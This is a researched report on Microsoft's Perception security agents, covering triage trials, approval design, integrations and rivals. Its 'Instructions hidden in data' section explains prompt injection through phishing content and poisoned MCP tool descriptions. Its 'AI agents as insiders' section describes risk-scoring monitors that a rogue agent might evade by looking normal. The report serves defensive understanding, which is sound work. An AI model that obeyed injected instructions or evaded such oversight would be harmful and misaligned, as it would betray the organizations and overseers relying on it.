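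This calculation assumes that the analyst would have caught both attacks, but analysts also miss attacks, and they often don't get to an alert at all. According to Microsoft's internal figures, which Freitas and Gharib cite, organizations can face up to 232 incidents a day, and 51% are never resolved. An agent that misses a quarter of attacks is better than leaving alerts unread, but it could make things worse for a team that already reads every alert carefully.

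### A trial with 167 analysts

One controlled trial, by Microsoft's James Bono, compared analysts who had an agent's help with analysts who worked unaided. It tested an earlier product, the Phishing Triage Agent, which judges emails that employees report as suspicious. Microsoft says in its documentation that its Security Alert Triage Agent is the same agent, extended to some alerts about accounts and cloud services. Perception's Triage Agent seems to be a successor to these.

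In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. The first worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. The third received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would react. Each analyst got 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent's verdicts were wrong on two, a malicious email labeled harmless and a harmless one labeled malicious. It therefore caught four of the five malicious emails (80%), and 19 of its 20 "harmless" verdicts were right (95%). Bono chose the 80% rate because it was close to Microsoft's measurements on large random samples.

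The product closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts normally see only the rest. Bono estimated the effect by combining the analysts' decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others. Analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no mistakes and about 12% of the emails were malicious, and 3.1 times as many if the agent was right 80% of the time and 20% were malicious. More than three quarters of the gain came from not having to read the emails the agent had closed.

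The effect on missed attacks is less clear. Analysts without the agent found 79% of the malicious emails. With an agent that was right 80% of the time, analysts and agent together found 70%. After Bono adjusted for experience, the gap was four points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the gains did not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss of ten points.

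The planted errors produced the most worrying result. When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Analysts who saw its verdict did not defer to the agent in the same way when it wrongly called an email malicious.

Bono takes this as a reason to close the "harmless" emails without review, since analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. This makes sense if analysts' time is the main concern, because Microsoft says that in most organizations more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms. But analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of those attacks, and they would catch none if the emails were closed without review.

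Microsoft reports that the Phishing Triage Agent saves analysts at St. Luke's University Health Network more than 200 hours a month. That is more than one full-time job and a real benefit to a hospital. But Microsoft's customer figures don't include the agents' errors, and an agent that let many malicious emails through could save just as much time.

### Studies of other agents

Researchers at the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida tested their own agent in a university's security operations center. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 months there, during which two of the researchers worked as analysts. In the last four months, the researchers let other experienced analysts use the agent. It collected evidence and drafted reports but couldn't change any system.

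The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91% of 108 cases, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67% and deleted its recommended action in 34 cases. So they trusted the agent more to gather evidence than to interpret it.

Many disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the agent lacked. The agent was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which detects a service that can make a private computer reachable from the internet. This could be alarming on a company's network, but the analysts knew that students often set up such connections for their own projects. Perception's security context may supply some facts of this kind, but sensors don't record what students tend to do for their own projects.

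The analysts also wanted to see the evidence for themselves. An agent's written explanation saves little time if the analyst has to redo the investigation to check it. In the agent's first four weeks, they used it for only three cases, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches. After the researchers made it attach screenshots of the original sources, analysts used it for another 105 cases over about two months.

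The agent saved its heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of the time per case, measured against the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes manually. Three people handled 100 of the 108 cases, and they chose which cases to give the agent. The study is good evidence of how analysts use such a tool, but the researchers didn't independently check the verdicts.

Benchmarks can check an agent's verdicts because the right answers are known in advance. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 475 real attacks and 319 false alarms. The agent missed 14 of the attacks (3%) and treated 85 of the false alarms as attacks (27%).

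More than half of the cases in that test were attacks, compared with 10 of the 1,000 alerts in the shoe shop's queue. At the same error rates, the agent would probably catch nine or all 10 of the shop's attacks, but it would also raise about 264 false alarms. Analysts would have 27% as many alerts to read, and more than 95% of those would still be harmless.

How much an AI tool helps can also depend on how it presents information. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a small study of a tool that points out the relevant details of an alert, participants judged 86.5% of alerts correctly with one version of the tool and 65.4% without it. They also took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. With a second version, they were no more accurate than without the tool, perhaps partly because they used that version last.

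*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which has a Microsoft co-author, is probably the test closest to the Attack Investigation Agent's work. Agents must answer questions about an attack by searching security logs. A published score for Perception on this test would be more informative than MDASH's CyberGym score.

### What a convincing test would record

When the preview opened in August, United Nations University noted that Microsoft had not yet published a record of how its controls behave when an agent is wrong. It advised customers to compare the agents' findings with past incidents and to test what happens when a repair has to be undone. A larger trial could randomly assign some incidents to the agents and leave the rest to analysts working as before. It should assign whole incidents rather than single alerts, because otherwise the two groups could work on different parts of the same attack.

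Missed attacks are the hardest thing to measure. Analysts can recheck a sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict, but if they check 300 and find no attacks, as many as 1% of dismissed alerts could still be attacks. Among the 754 alerts dismissed in the shoe shop example, that would be seven or eight attacks, nearly all the attacks in the example.

Staging attacks is more efficient, because the testers then know what the agent should detect. If human testers staged 50 attacks and the agent caught 45, its true detection rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. Perception's own red agents shouldn't stage all of them, since they may share blind spots with the blue agents that have to detect the attacks.

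False alarms are easier to count, but the trial should also record how much time analysts spend on them. Forty alerts that each take a minute to dismiss are a smaller problem than five that each take an afternoon.

If analysts rarely change an agent's verdicts, the agent may be very good, or the analysts may have stopped checking. Bono's method of planting wrong verdicts can distinguish between the two.

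Harmful repairs include any change that causes an outage, blocks legitimate users or has to be reversed, such as a firewall rule that stops customers from searching for "women's boots". People still approve most of Perception's repairs, so the trial should also count harmful proposals that reviewers stopped. Otherwise an agent could appear safe because reviewers caught its mistakes, and the customer might then decide that the reviewers are no longer needed.

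Finally, the trial should measure the time from the first sign of a problem until someone confirms that the attack no longer works. TÜV SÜD's 15-minute figure covers only the time until the agent returned its findings, before the repair. The results should include the slowest repairs as well as the typical one, because the average can be two days even if one flaw stayed open for three months.

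## Who approves the agents' actions, and what could go wrong?

After an agent returns its findings, a person usually has to approve the response before anything changes. Microsoft promises human approval for "high-impact" actions and kept this requirement when the product went on general sale (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft Perception coordinates security response agents*). The customer still has to decide which actions count as high-impact, who approves them, and how to ensure that person is available when a request arrives.

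### Identities, permissions, approvals and logs

Each agent has its own identity, much like an employee's account, so an administrator can use the records to see which agent did what and can restrict one agent without stopping the others. According to Montenegro, Microsoft handles this through Agent 365, its product for managing AI agents, and Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their accounts.

By default, Microsoft lets each agent read and change only what its job requires, a practice called least privilege. The Triage Agent, for example, has to read alerts but has no reason to change a firewall. United Nations University reports that staff roles determine who can deploy, configure and work with the agents.

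An agent requests approval before it takes a critical action. The reviewer can approve or reject the recommendation, or intervene in the session. Microsoft also logs every action.

Microsoft's product page adds that Perception "inherits your existing governance and compliance policies". This saves the customer from writing a second set of rules, but carries over any mistakes in the old ones. The shoe shop let Dana keep an administrator role for a year after the project ended, so its rules for agents may be just as lax.

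### What counts as "high-impact"?

Microsoft and its customers share control over the agents' actions. Microsoft determines what the agents can do, and in the first preview they can't make repairs without approval. It tells customers that, within those limits, "you set the guardrails". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) likewise says customers are responsible for deciding which actions need approval and how narrowly to limit each agent.

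The default settings are less clear. Microsoft's product page says Perception "asks for approval before critical actions", which suggests that approval is on by default. United Nations University, summarizing the documentation, writes that high-impact actions "can require" approval, which sounds more like an option. The product page doesn't list which actions need approval by default, so buyers should ask for a list. The university also asks whether customers can change the approval rules.

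A list of actions may not be enough, because the same action can be minor on one machine and serious on another. If an agent isolates Sam's laptop in the warehouse, Sam can borrow another one, but if it isolates the server that runs the checkout, the shop can't sell shoes.

WWT advises customers to define which actions need approval and write down who is responsible for what before giving the agents a wider reach. For the checkout server, the security team may know the most about an attack, but the sales manager knows what an hour offline costs. They should agree on a rule beforehand, since they probably won't have time during an attack.

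### An 85-minute attack at night

Microsoft sells Perception on speed, but it also requires a person's approval for the actions that matter most. Suppose a phishing campaign as fast as the 85-minute one that Microsoft described in November begins at 23:00 at a company whose security staff return at 08:00. The other times here are invented:

1. At 23:00, the first phishing messages arrive.
2. At 23:10, an employee falls for one. The attacker gets into the employee's account, and Defender raises an alert.
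3. At 23:25, an agent finishes its investigation and recommends containing the account.
4. At 00:25, the campaign ends.
5. At 08:00, an analyst opens the request, and approves it a minute later.

The agent took 15 minutes, but the request then waited more than eight and a half hours. If the agent had finished in one minute, the company would still have contained the account at 08:01.

The company could have arranged the approval differently:

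| Who approves | Account contained at | Attacker's time in the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The morning shift | 08:01 | 8 hours 51 minutes |
| Someone on call, who takes 20 minutes to respond | 23:45 | 35 minutes |
| Nobody, because the company approved the action in advance | 23:25 | 15 minutes |

Most of the improvement comes from having somebody on call, which doesn't require giving the agents more freedom. Large companies often have a night shift already. A small company may have three people in IT, and if the agents wake one of them six times a night, that person will soon start approving requests half asleep.

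Containing one account might not end the campaign either, since the attacker could be sending the messages from somewhere else. But it would stop the attacker from reading that employee's mail overnight.

### Approving reversible actions in advance

The argument for advance approval is that some mistakes are easy to correct. If an agent wrongly isolates a laptop at 23:25, an analyst can reconnect it in the morning, and the employee may never notice. Microsoft plans to let agents take reversible steps on their own, but not riskier ones, which fits this reasoning. Montenegro thinks this caution is right, because getting an agent to propose a fix is easier than building enough trust to let it apply one.

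A rough calculation can help decide which actions to approve in advance. Suppose an attacker left on a machine until morning causes $20,000 in losses on average, and isolating the machine prevents them. If a night without the laptop costs $200 in lost work, automatic isolation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 1% (200 ÷ 20,000). For the checkout server, where a night offline might cost $15,000 in sales, the chance has to be above 75%. The two machines therefore need different rules for automatic isolation.

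There are several arguments against it:

- An action can be reversible without being harmless. The shop can reconnect the checkout server, but the customers who went elsewhere have already bought their shoes.
- An agent can repeat a mistake very quickly. Isolating one laptop by accident is a nuisance, whereas isolating 400 closes the office.
- An attacker who knows the rule can try to set it off, for example by making a healthy server look infected.
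- The agent might contain the account that an administrator needs to undo the action.

A company could deal with most of these problems by exempting a few essential machines and accounts and capping the number of automatic actions per hour. With such limits, advance approval seems sensible for ordinary laptops and accounts. Whether this is practical in Perception depends on how much customers can adjust the approval rules.

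### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Perception's agents build on one another's work, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose four agents handle a finding in turn and each is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and nobody catches any, all four will be right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Forrester notes that agents can also take a different path on each run, so a problem may not reappear when someone tries to reproduce it.

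The shoe shop has a forgotten test copy of its website, which the Recon Agent could record as the live shop. The blue agents would then correctly rank the flaw in its search box as urgent, a green agent would propose a good firewall rule, and the IT team would approve it. But the rule would protect only the test copy, leaving the real shop as exposed as before. If a red agent then checked the repair using the same map, it would report success.

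Microsoft's main defense is the session record, which should help staff trace the error back to the map, but only once someone suspects an error. The person approving the rule sees that several agents agree, which looks like strong evidence even though they all relied on the same wrong entry. It would be safer to check the result against something outside the shared map, in this case by testing the address that customers actually visit.

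### Instructions hidden in data

An AI model receives both its instructions and the material it has to analyze as text, and it can mistake the material for instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in something the agent will read. Security agents are especially exposed because much of what they read comes from attackers, including phishing emails and requests to a website.

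Attackers can also manipulate agents through their tools. A tool that an agent reaches through MCP comes with a written description of what it does, which the agent relies on to decide when to use it. Microsoft has warned, according to TechRepublic, that a poisoned description can lead an authorized agent to disclose data or take unintended actions. The resulting requests look legitimate because the agent has permission to make them.

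Microsoft Defender guards against this in a related product, Windows 365 for Agents, which gives AI agents their own cloud computers. Defender checks the agents' requests to tools before they run and blocks unsafe ones, according to Microsoft's documentation. The documentation doesn't establish whether Defender checks Perception's agents in the same way.

Human approval should stop a misled agent from taking an action such as switching off a firewall. It is less useful when the Triage Agent is misled into calling an attack harmless, because a rule requiring approval for high-impact actions probably wouldn't cover that judgment.

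### Permissions that are too broad

In July, Microsoft (2026) warned that an agent without a managed identity and least-privilege access can read or change sensitive data beyond what anyone intended. It said that agents chain actions across systems while "no single human explicitly approves each step". TechRepublic adds that many companies designed their identity and monitoring systems mainly for human users.

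An agent that can see more can usually investigate better, so it is very tempting to grant too much access. Montenegro warns that relying on autonomous agents concentrates trust and increases the "blast radius", the damage a single failure can do.

Forrester recommends limiting each agent separately, even when the agents work as a team, which is possible because Perception's agents have separate identities. But narrow permissions can add up to broad ones if agents exchange information. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can post on GitHub. Neither could publish the records alone, but if the first includes a few as evidence in a message to the second, the second might copy them into a public pull request. An organization using Perception should therefore check what the agents pass to one another as well as what each can open.

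### A repair that breaks a working system

Suppose Dana once wrote a small program that sends each day's orders to the warehouse at midnight, and it still runs under Dana's account, using the leftover administrator role. The green agent recommends removing the role because that seems likely to protect the customer database, and the IT team agrees because nobody else remembers the program. The program then fails, and Sam has no orders to pack the next morning.

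Approval didn't prevent this mistake because the reviewer was missing the same fact as the agent. The shop therefore needs a quick way to undo the change. It could restore the role within minutes once somebody linked the problem to the missing role, then give the program its own account with less access. United Nations University asks what rollback mechanisms Perception has.

Some changes can't be undone. For instance, an update may convert a database to a format that the old program can't open, and any orders that arrive afterwards exist only in the new format. Before approving a change like that, the shop needs to make a backup and test the change on a copy of the system.

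### Approving everything

A reviewer who has approved 99 sensible requests will probably read the hundredth less carefully. In Bono's trial, analysts tended to agree when an agent wrongly called an email harmless.

Software can make this worse. Microsoft's *The Action center* explains that in Defender's older approval queue, which is separate from Perception's, staff can approve several actions of the same type at once. This is reasonable for 40 copies of one malicious file, but dangerous if one of the 40 files is actually one the accounting program needs.

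The number of repairs is also rising. Microsoft fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its November updates, up from fewer than 100 in March, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which relays reporting by Dark Reading. Reviewers are likely to have more to do, though not a thousand separate approvals, because one update can fix many flaws.

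Perception's logs can show that somebody approved an action, but not that the person understood it. Requiring approval for more actions may not help, because each request gets less attention. A company that lets agents isolate ordinary laptops without approval, and has people review only actions on the checkout server, could end up safer than one that requires approval for every action.

### How far Microsoft follows the analysts' advice

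Forrester published its advice on the day of the launch, before customers could try the product. Microsoft's documented controls meet part of it:

| Forrester's advice | What Microsoft documents | What customers still need to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the agents' work observable by default | A log of every action, and sessions that show the agents' reasoning | Whether the logs include the messages between agents |
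| Give each agent only the access it needs, when it needs it | Separate identities, and least-privilege access by default | Whether access ends when the task does |
| Keep agents from taking irreversible actions | Approval before critical actions | Which actions count as critical, and how to undo them |
| Supply clean, well-structured data | A shared security context | How much of the organization it covers |

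Microsoft's approach matches outside recommendations most closely on observability. TechRepublic sets a slightly higher standard, asking for a complete record of inputs, decisions, approvals and outcomes, and United Nations University wants customers to be able to export it. The approach matches least closely on irreversible actions. Forrester wants permissions that prevent agents from taking them, while Microsoft relies on a person to reject them.

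United Nations University asks whether a customer can enforce separation of duties among its own staff, so that the same person can't loosen an approval rule and then use it. It also recommends testing approvals in realistic incidents. For the 85-minute attack, that would mean sending an unannounced approval request at 23:25 on a weeknight and timing the answer.

### AI agents as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft extended Project Perception to monitor the AI agents that customers use for other work. It treats these agents as possible insider threats, a term that usually refers to employees who misuse the access their company gave them. Microsoft argues that an agent can behave unpredictably even if no attacker has compromised it, because developers train advanced models to achieve outcomes rather than to exercise an organization's judgment (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft expands Project Perception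 to police AI agents*).

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had made a similar case in an essay nine days earlier, arguing that safeguards belong outside the model. The most trustworthy system, Nadella wrote, will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, quotes the essay and describes how the new controls work:

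1. Microsoft's software finds the agents on employees' computers and gives each one an identity.
2. An agent gets access for one task at a time, and never more authority than the person it works for.
3. The software keeps a risk score for each agent, which rises when the agent's behavior drifts from what its user or organization intended.
4. As the score rises, the agent loses freedom. It might first lose the ability to change anything, then have to wait for human approval, and finally stop altogether.
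5. A change in the score also starts an investigation by Guardian Agents, a new team within Perception. They can recommend containment or apply it on their own, while people control the policies and approval rules.

Suppose the agent that writes the shoe shop's newsletter starts opening salary files. Its score should rise. Taking away its ability to make changes wouldn't help much, because the problem is what it is reading. The shop would also need to cut off its access to the files.

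The gradual restrictions partly answer Montenegro's criticism of emergency shutdowns in November, which was that a kill switch acts late, stops the whole agent and depends on detection that agents can interfere with. Microsoft's task-by-task access limits an agent before anything goes wrong. The monitoring runs outside the agent's container, the closed environment in which the agent works, so a compromised agent can't switch the monitoring off, Riley reports. But the score still depends on detection, so an agent whose misbehavior looks normal could avoid restrictions.

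Guardian Agents also seem to have more freedom than the Attack Investigation Agent, which only recommends isolating a device. This makes some sense when they pause a newsletter agent for an hour, which is usually harmless, but less sense when they pause an agent that processes a hospital's medicine orders.

### What had shipped by early December

Agent detection is the feature most clearly shown to have been released. By October, Microsoft's tools could detect 60 types of agents on employees' computers, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. ThreatRoundup reports that Microsoft planned to raise this to 65. At Ignite in November, Microsoft presented controls for restricting unapproved agents on Windows.

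It is harder to establish whether the risk scores and changing permissions are available yet. Riley writes that Microsoft had introduced them. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* that the company "is adding" the controls, and Bishop (2026) writes in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* that the new features "will assess" each agent's risk. Customers should therefore confirm which features they can switch on today.

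Riley reports that Microsoft added the playbooks for Guardian Agents on 19 October. The agents themselves were apparently not yet generally available a month later, since Kovacs doesn't list them among the five that were. Microsoft also wants future controls to examine why an agent acts, which Lagonsin reports would require more insight into the models' reasoning.

Neither Riley nor Lagonsin reports that the new supervision covers Perception's own agents. It could be applied to them, since Perception already uses Entra Agent ID, the identity system that Microsoft extended in October. The limit on authority would need to be adjusted, because a Triage Agent that starts on a trigger isn't working for any particular person.

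By Nadella's reasoning, Perception's agents should be among the first to be supervised, since they can read security records from across a company. But supervision would also bring a risk. If a Guardian Agent wrongly stopped the Triage Agent during an attack, alerts would pile up when the company most needed them sorted, and an attacker might try to cause this. A customer would therefore want a person to approve any shutdown of the Triage Agent during an attack, even late at night.

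## How does it connect with partners' products and compare with rivals?

Project Perception's agents reach most systems through Microsoft's own products. In its launch post, Microsoft described Project Perception as "deeply integrated across Microsoft Security products." It didn't name any other company's security product that connects to Perception, either in that post or in its July roundup of security news (Microsoft, 2026). Techzine advised readers to see the product mainly as a new way of bringing together Microsoft's own security tools. Kovacs reported that integrations were still in preview in November.

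An integration can let the agents read another product's records or make changes through that product. A customer who hears that Perception "works with" a certain firewall should ask which of these the integration allows.

### Reading other companies' data

In November, Microsoft announced that three agents could use data from "specific third-party vendors", with more vendors to follow. Each agent uses the data differently:

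- The Triage Agent can take in alerts from the other vendors' products.
- The Attack Investigation Agent can follow evidence into their records.
- The Detection Authoring Agent can write detections that use their tables. One rule could then combine another company's laptop records with Microsoft's sign-in records.

Customers need the current list of vendors for each agent, because "specific" vendors are probably a small share of the products that can send data to Microsoft. Spcnet.it reports that Microsoft counts more than 500 connectors to outside products, and over 165 trillion signals a day from these and its own sources. A connector only copies records from one system into another. Before an agent can make good use of them, several more things usually have to happen:

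1. Software translates the column names. One product may call the user "AccountName" and another "user_name".
2. Software matches people and devices. It has to recognize that "dana" on a laptop is the same person as the Dana who signs in to Microsoft's email.
3. The agent has to interpret the records correctly. In one product, "blocked" may mean that it stopped a program, and in another that it only showed a warning.

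If the second step fails, the security context shows Dana as two unconnected people, and the agents can't find a path from the laptop to the database. Nobody gets an error message, because all the records arrived. Microsoft has an AI tool that helps build connectors for Sentinel, but a new connector helps the agents only if the later steps work too.

Some partners' products connect to Security Copilot instead. Tanium, which makes software for managing laptops and servers, offers its own triage agents there. When an alert appears, Tanium's agent collects the programs that were running, the affected devices and the user's details from Entra ID, according to Security Point Break (2025). By contrast, the November feature gives Microsoft's agents access to other companies' data.

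### Changing things in other companies' products

Perception's actuators can isolate a device, revoke someone's access or block a compromised AI agent, according to Spcnet.it. On its product page, Microsoft describes the sensors as part of its own security products and doesn't mention actuators in other companies' products.

Microsoft Defender can already respond to attacks through some other companies' systems when those companies cooperate. In 2025, Microsoft extended Defender's automatic attack disruption to Amazon's cloud, the sign-in service Okta and the email security company Proofpoint, UC Today reports. Perception's agents may eventually be able to use the same connections, but customers shouldn't assume that they already can.

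Microsoft's documentation lists the kinds of outside software that work with Defender, including software that automates responses to attacks. A customer could perhaps also use such software to pass an agent's recommendation indirectly to another product, but would have to build and maintain that link and decide who approves what goes through it.

### A shop with another company's endpoint protection

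Suppose the shoe shop uses Microsoft for accounts, email and its cloud database, but guards its laptops and servers with another company's software, known as endpoint protection. The attack on Dana is the same as before. The attacker sends the fake invoice, steals the sign-in data, logs in from abroad and copies the customer database.

Microsoft's products have records of the email, the login and the copying. Only the other company's product recorded the theft on the laptop. What Perception's agents can find out depends on how the shop connects that product:

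| Connection | What the agents see of the theft |
| --- | --- |
| None | Nothing |
| Alerts only | Nothing, because the theft didn't raise an alert |
| Full records, from a vendor that Perception supports | The program and the time it ran |

With either of the first two connections, the Attack Investigation Agent could still produce a convincing report. It might conclude that Dana typed a password into a fake website, and recommend containing the account and resetting the password. If the shop did both, the program would steal the new sign-in data when Dana signed in again on the same laptop the next morning.

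The agents' ability to respond also varies:

| Response | Product that makes the change | What Perception's agents can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contain Dana's account | Entra ID | Recommend it |
| Update the browser | Intune, if the shop manages its laptops that way | Coordinate the update (preview) |
| Isolate the laptop | The other company's product | Recommend it, if they know the laptop is infected |
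| Remove the malicious program | The other company's product | The same |

For the last two, somebody has to open the other company's product and make the change there, unless the customer has a working connection for sending actions to it. So the person on call at night needs access to both products. The other product also has to report the result to Microsoft. If it doesn't report that the laptop is isolated, the agents may recommend isolating it again or still treat it as a way into the database.

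The shop could solve these problems by switching to Defender for Endpoint, but it would lose the independent check that the other company's product provides. If an attacker evades Microsoft's detection on laptops, Perception's agents may lack the same evidence, whereas a different product might still raise an alert.

Before deciding, the shop could run a harmless test program on one laptop, trigger an investigation of that user's account, and see whether the agent mentions the program. The test would take an afternoon, and the shop would learn more from it than from a list of connectors.

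### Firms that run security for customers

Many smaller companies have no SOC of their own, so they pay an outside firm to watch their alerts. Some of these firms leave the repairs to the customer.

Woodgate told CRN that these firms could also do the repairs, because they have the people and now have "the tools to do that end to end". They could then sell repairs as well as monitoring. Woodgate expects Project Perception to help them earn higher margins.

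A rough calculation shows why this might appeal to them. Suppose a firm has 50 customers, each with 20 weaknesses a month that each take a specialist four hours to fix. That is 4,000 hours of work a month, or 25 full-time employees. If agents investigate each weakness and draft the repair, and the specialist then needs only an hour and a half, the total falls to 1,500 hours, or nine or ten employees. If the agents also rank the weaknesses and the firm fixes only the worst five for each customer, two or three people could do the work. The firm would have to pay for the agents' work out of its revenue.

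Repairing systems is also riskier than watching them. An outside firm probably won't know about Dana's old program for sending orders to the warehouse. A repair could stop those orders, so the contract needs to specify who pays if that happens. A firm that can change settings at 50 companies is also a more valuable target for attackers than one that can only read their alerts.

At an event shortly before Perception's launch, Aarti Borkar, a vice president in Microsoft's security business, said that Microsoft's partners could already resolve 60% to 70% of incidents automatically, CRN reports. If that is right, the incidents left for Perception are probably the harder ones. Small and midsize partners' revenue from managed services was growing by 42% a year, and Borkar expected the "agentic opportunity" to add to that.

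Microsoft also introduced a bonus for partners that replace certain competitors' products, and partners can earn up to 80% more than before for each Sentinel project. They receive part of that project money when the customer's usage reaches a target. A partner may have good technical reasons for telling the shoe shop to drop its other endpoint product, but the shop should ask whether the partner gets a bonus for the switch.

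Microsoft also competes with these partners. Its staff detect and respond to attacks for customers through a service called Defender Experts MDR, which it extended in July to cover data from other companies' products and clouds (Microsoft). Customers who use a mix of products can therefore pay Microsoft's analysts to look at data that Perception's agents may not yet support.

Some of the work partners sell has little to do with agents. Kelly Yeh, president of the Microsoft partner Phalanx Technology Group, told CRN that customers increasingly want security training for their employees.

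### Google and Wiz

Microsoft wasn't the first large company with AI for security. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026) notes that Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber the week before Microsoft's event. Cisco also had its own security model. But these are AI models, so they compete more directly with MDASH and its new model than with Perception.

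Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, is a closer rival. It had already released red, blue and green agents when Microsoft announced its own. According to Forrester, Wiz gives users ways to coordinate its agents, while Perception's agents are built to work together from the start.

How much this matters depends on what the user has to do. If somebody at the shoe shop has to pass each red finding to a blue agent by hand, findings will wait in a queue, as tickets did for the developer. If the user can set up the sequence once and leave it running, the result is close to a Perception playbook. A buyer could compare the two by counting how many times a person has to step in between when a flaw is found and when a proposed fix is ready.

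Google's approach to code repair looks much like Microsoft's. Montenegro writes that Google's CodeMender agent rewrites vulnerable code and tests the result, but a developer still receives the patch before it goes into use. Perception's green agents also handed their patches to a developer in the launch demonstrations, so both companies' patches still had to wait for a developer.

### CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks

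CrowdStrike is best known for endpoint protection, so it could be the other company in the shoe shop example. It markets its AI system, Charlotte AI, as the "brain of the agentic SOC", according to Security Point Break. *AWS CrowdStrike partnership takes on agentic AI threats* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike and Amazon's cloud division expanded their partnership in September 2026 to protect customers' AI agents, with products called Project QuiltWorks and Falcon IQ. CrowdStrike doesn't run a large public cloud, so a partnership like this can help it reach systems that Microsoft reaches through Azure.

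Montenegro lists six companies that are releasing some version of agentic security: Amazon, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, which is best known for firewalls. Montenegro concludes that having agents will soon be a basic requirement.

The companies differ more in where their data comes from. Here is what each would probably be best placed to record in the attack on Dana, judging by the products that made it successful:

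| Company | Best known for protecting | Part of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Accounts, email and Windows | The fake invoice and the login from abroad |
| Wiz | Cloud services | The leftover administrator role and the copied database |
| CrowdStrike | Laptops and servers | The theft of the sign-in data |
| Palo Alto Networks | Company networks | The stolen data leaving the office, if Dana was working there |

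All four have expanded well beyond these areas, and each can use some data from other companies' products. But judging from the table, a customer's existing products may matter more than the agents' names or colors. A company with CrowdStrike on every laptop and most of its systems in Amazon's cloud would give Perception's agents relatively little data unless it connected both.

Neither Forrester nor Montenegro compares how CrowdStrike's and Palo Alto Networks' agents handle repairs and approval. A buyer could ask each company whether its agents can, for example, isolate a laptop, contain an account or change a firewall rule on their own. The buyer should also ask whether the answer changes when the laptop or firewall comes from a competitor.

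### Coordination or installed base?

Forrester thinks Microsoft's real advantage is the coordination between agents. WWT similarly credits the system around the AI models more than the models themselves.

Montenegro argues that Microsoft has an advantage because its customers already use its accounts, Windows computers and management tools. Holeček, Microsoft Security's chief architect, made a similar argument to CRN, pointing to a huge installed base with sensors that can also carry out repairs. In a July 2026 survey by the research firm ETR, Microsoft's security products had reached about 77% of the market, down slightly from a year earlier.

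In the 77% figure, a company that uses Microsoft to protect its accounts and CrowdStrike to protect its laptops presumably counts the same as one that buys everything from Microsoft. The survey is therefore better evidence of how many companies Microsoft can easily sell Perception to than of how much activity the agents will be able to monitor in each one.

The two explanations are connected because coordination depends on the shared map, which is likely to be most complete where Microsoft's own sensors are. Forrester writes that agents get better results when the platform they run on has a fuller view of the organization.

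Microsoft's installed base looks harder to copy than its agents' coordination. Wiz already had agents in the same three roles, and a competitor could plausibly build better coordination within a year or two. Moving 5,000 employees' accounts and laptops to another company's products takes much longer. But as Montenegro notes, this presence gives Microsoft data and reach and doesn't make its agents effective. Customers may choose Perception because it is already in Defender, even if another company's agents would catch more attacks.

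One way to separate the explanations would be to stage the same attacks at two similar companies, one that uses only Microsoft's products and one that gets half of its products from other vendors. If Perception did almost as well at the second company, coordination would explain much of its success. If it did much worse there, that would suggest it depends mostly on Microsoft's own data.

Smaller security companies have reason to worry. Montenegro expects Microsoft to absorb single-purpose tools that work only within its own products, and specialists to survive where customers need depth and proof that a product works. A startup that only summarizes Defender alerts is in a weak position, while one that investigates attacks across five companies' products still offers something that Perception may not.

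Customers who choose Perception will also depend more on Microsoft's platform, even though Microsoft promises in its launch post that using several AI models keeps them from being "tied to any single model". If the shoe shop built up 60 detections in KQL and later moved to a competitor, it would probably have to translate and retest most of them. It might not be able to move its playbooks or the records of past sessions at all.

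Microsoft has a similar problem with its own suppliers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both provide it with models and compete with it. In July, it joined an NVIDIA-led alliance that supports open-weight models, which Montenegro sees as a way to weaken those two companies' power over prices. A customer can protect itself on a smaller scale by keeping its security records in a format that other products can read, along with a plain description of what each detection is supposed to catch.

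## Who could use it, when and at what price, including in South Africa?

Microsoft took Project Perception from announcement to general sale in less than four months:

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Who could use it | How Microsoft charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 July | Announcement of Project Perception | Not yet open | |
| 3 August | Preview | Microsoft Defender users, with unclear limits | By consumption, measured in Security Compute Units |
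| 17 November | General availability as Microsoft Perception | Microsoft Defender users | By consumption, either pay-as-you-go or through an AI Flex Plan |

CRN reported at the launch that Microsoft would extend Project Perception from Defender to its other security products over time. A company that relied entirely on another vendor's tools therefore probably couldn't just sign up.

### Was the August preview public or private?

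Accounts differ on who could join the preview. In its launch post, Microsoft called the preview public and said it was for "customers around the world". CRN, reporting from the launch event, called it private, and Forrester described it as open to selected customers. In November, Microsoft called it a "limited public preview".

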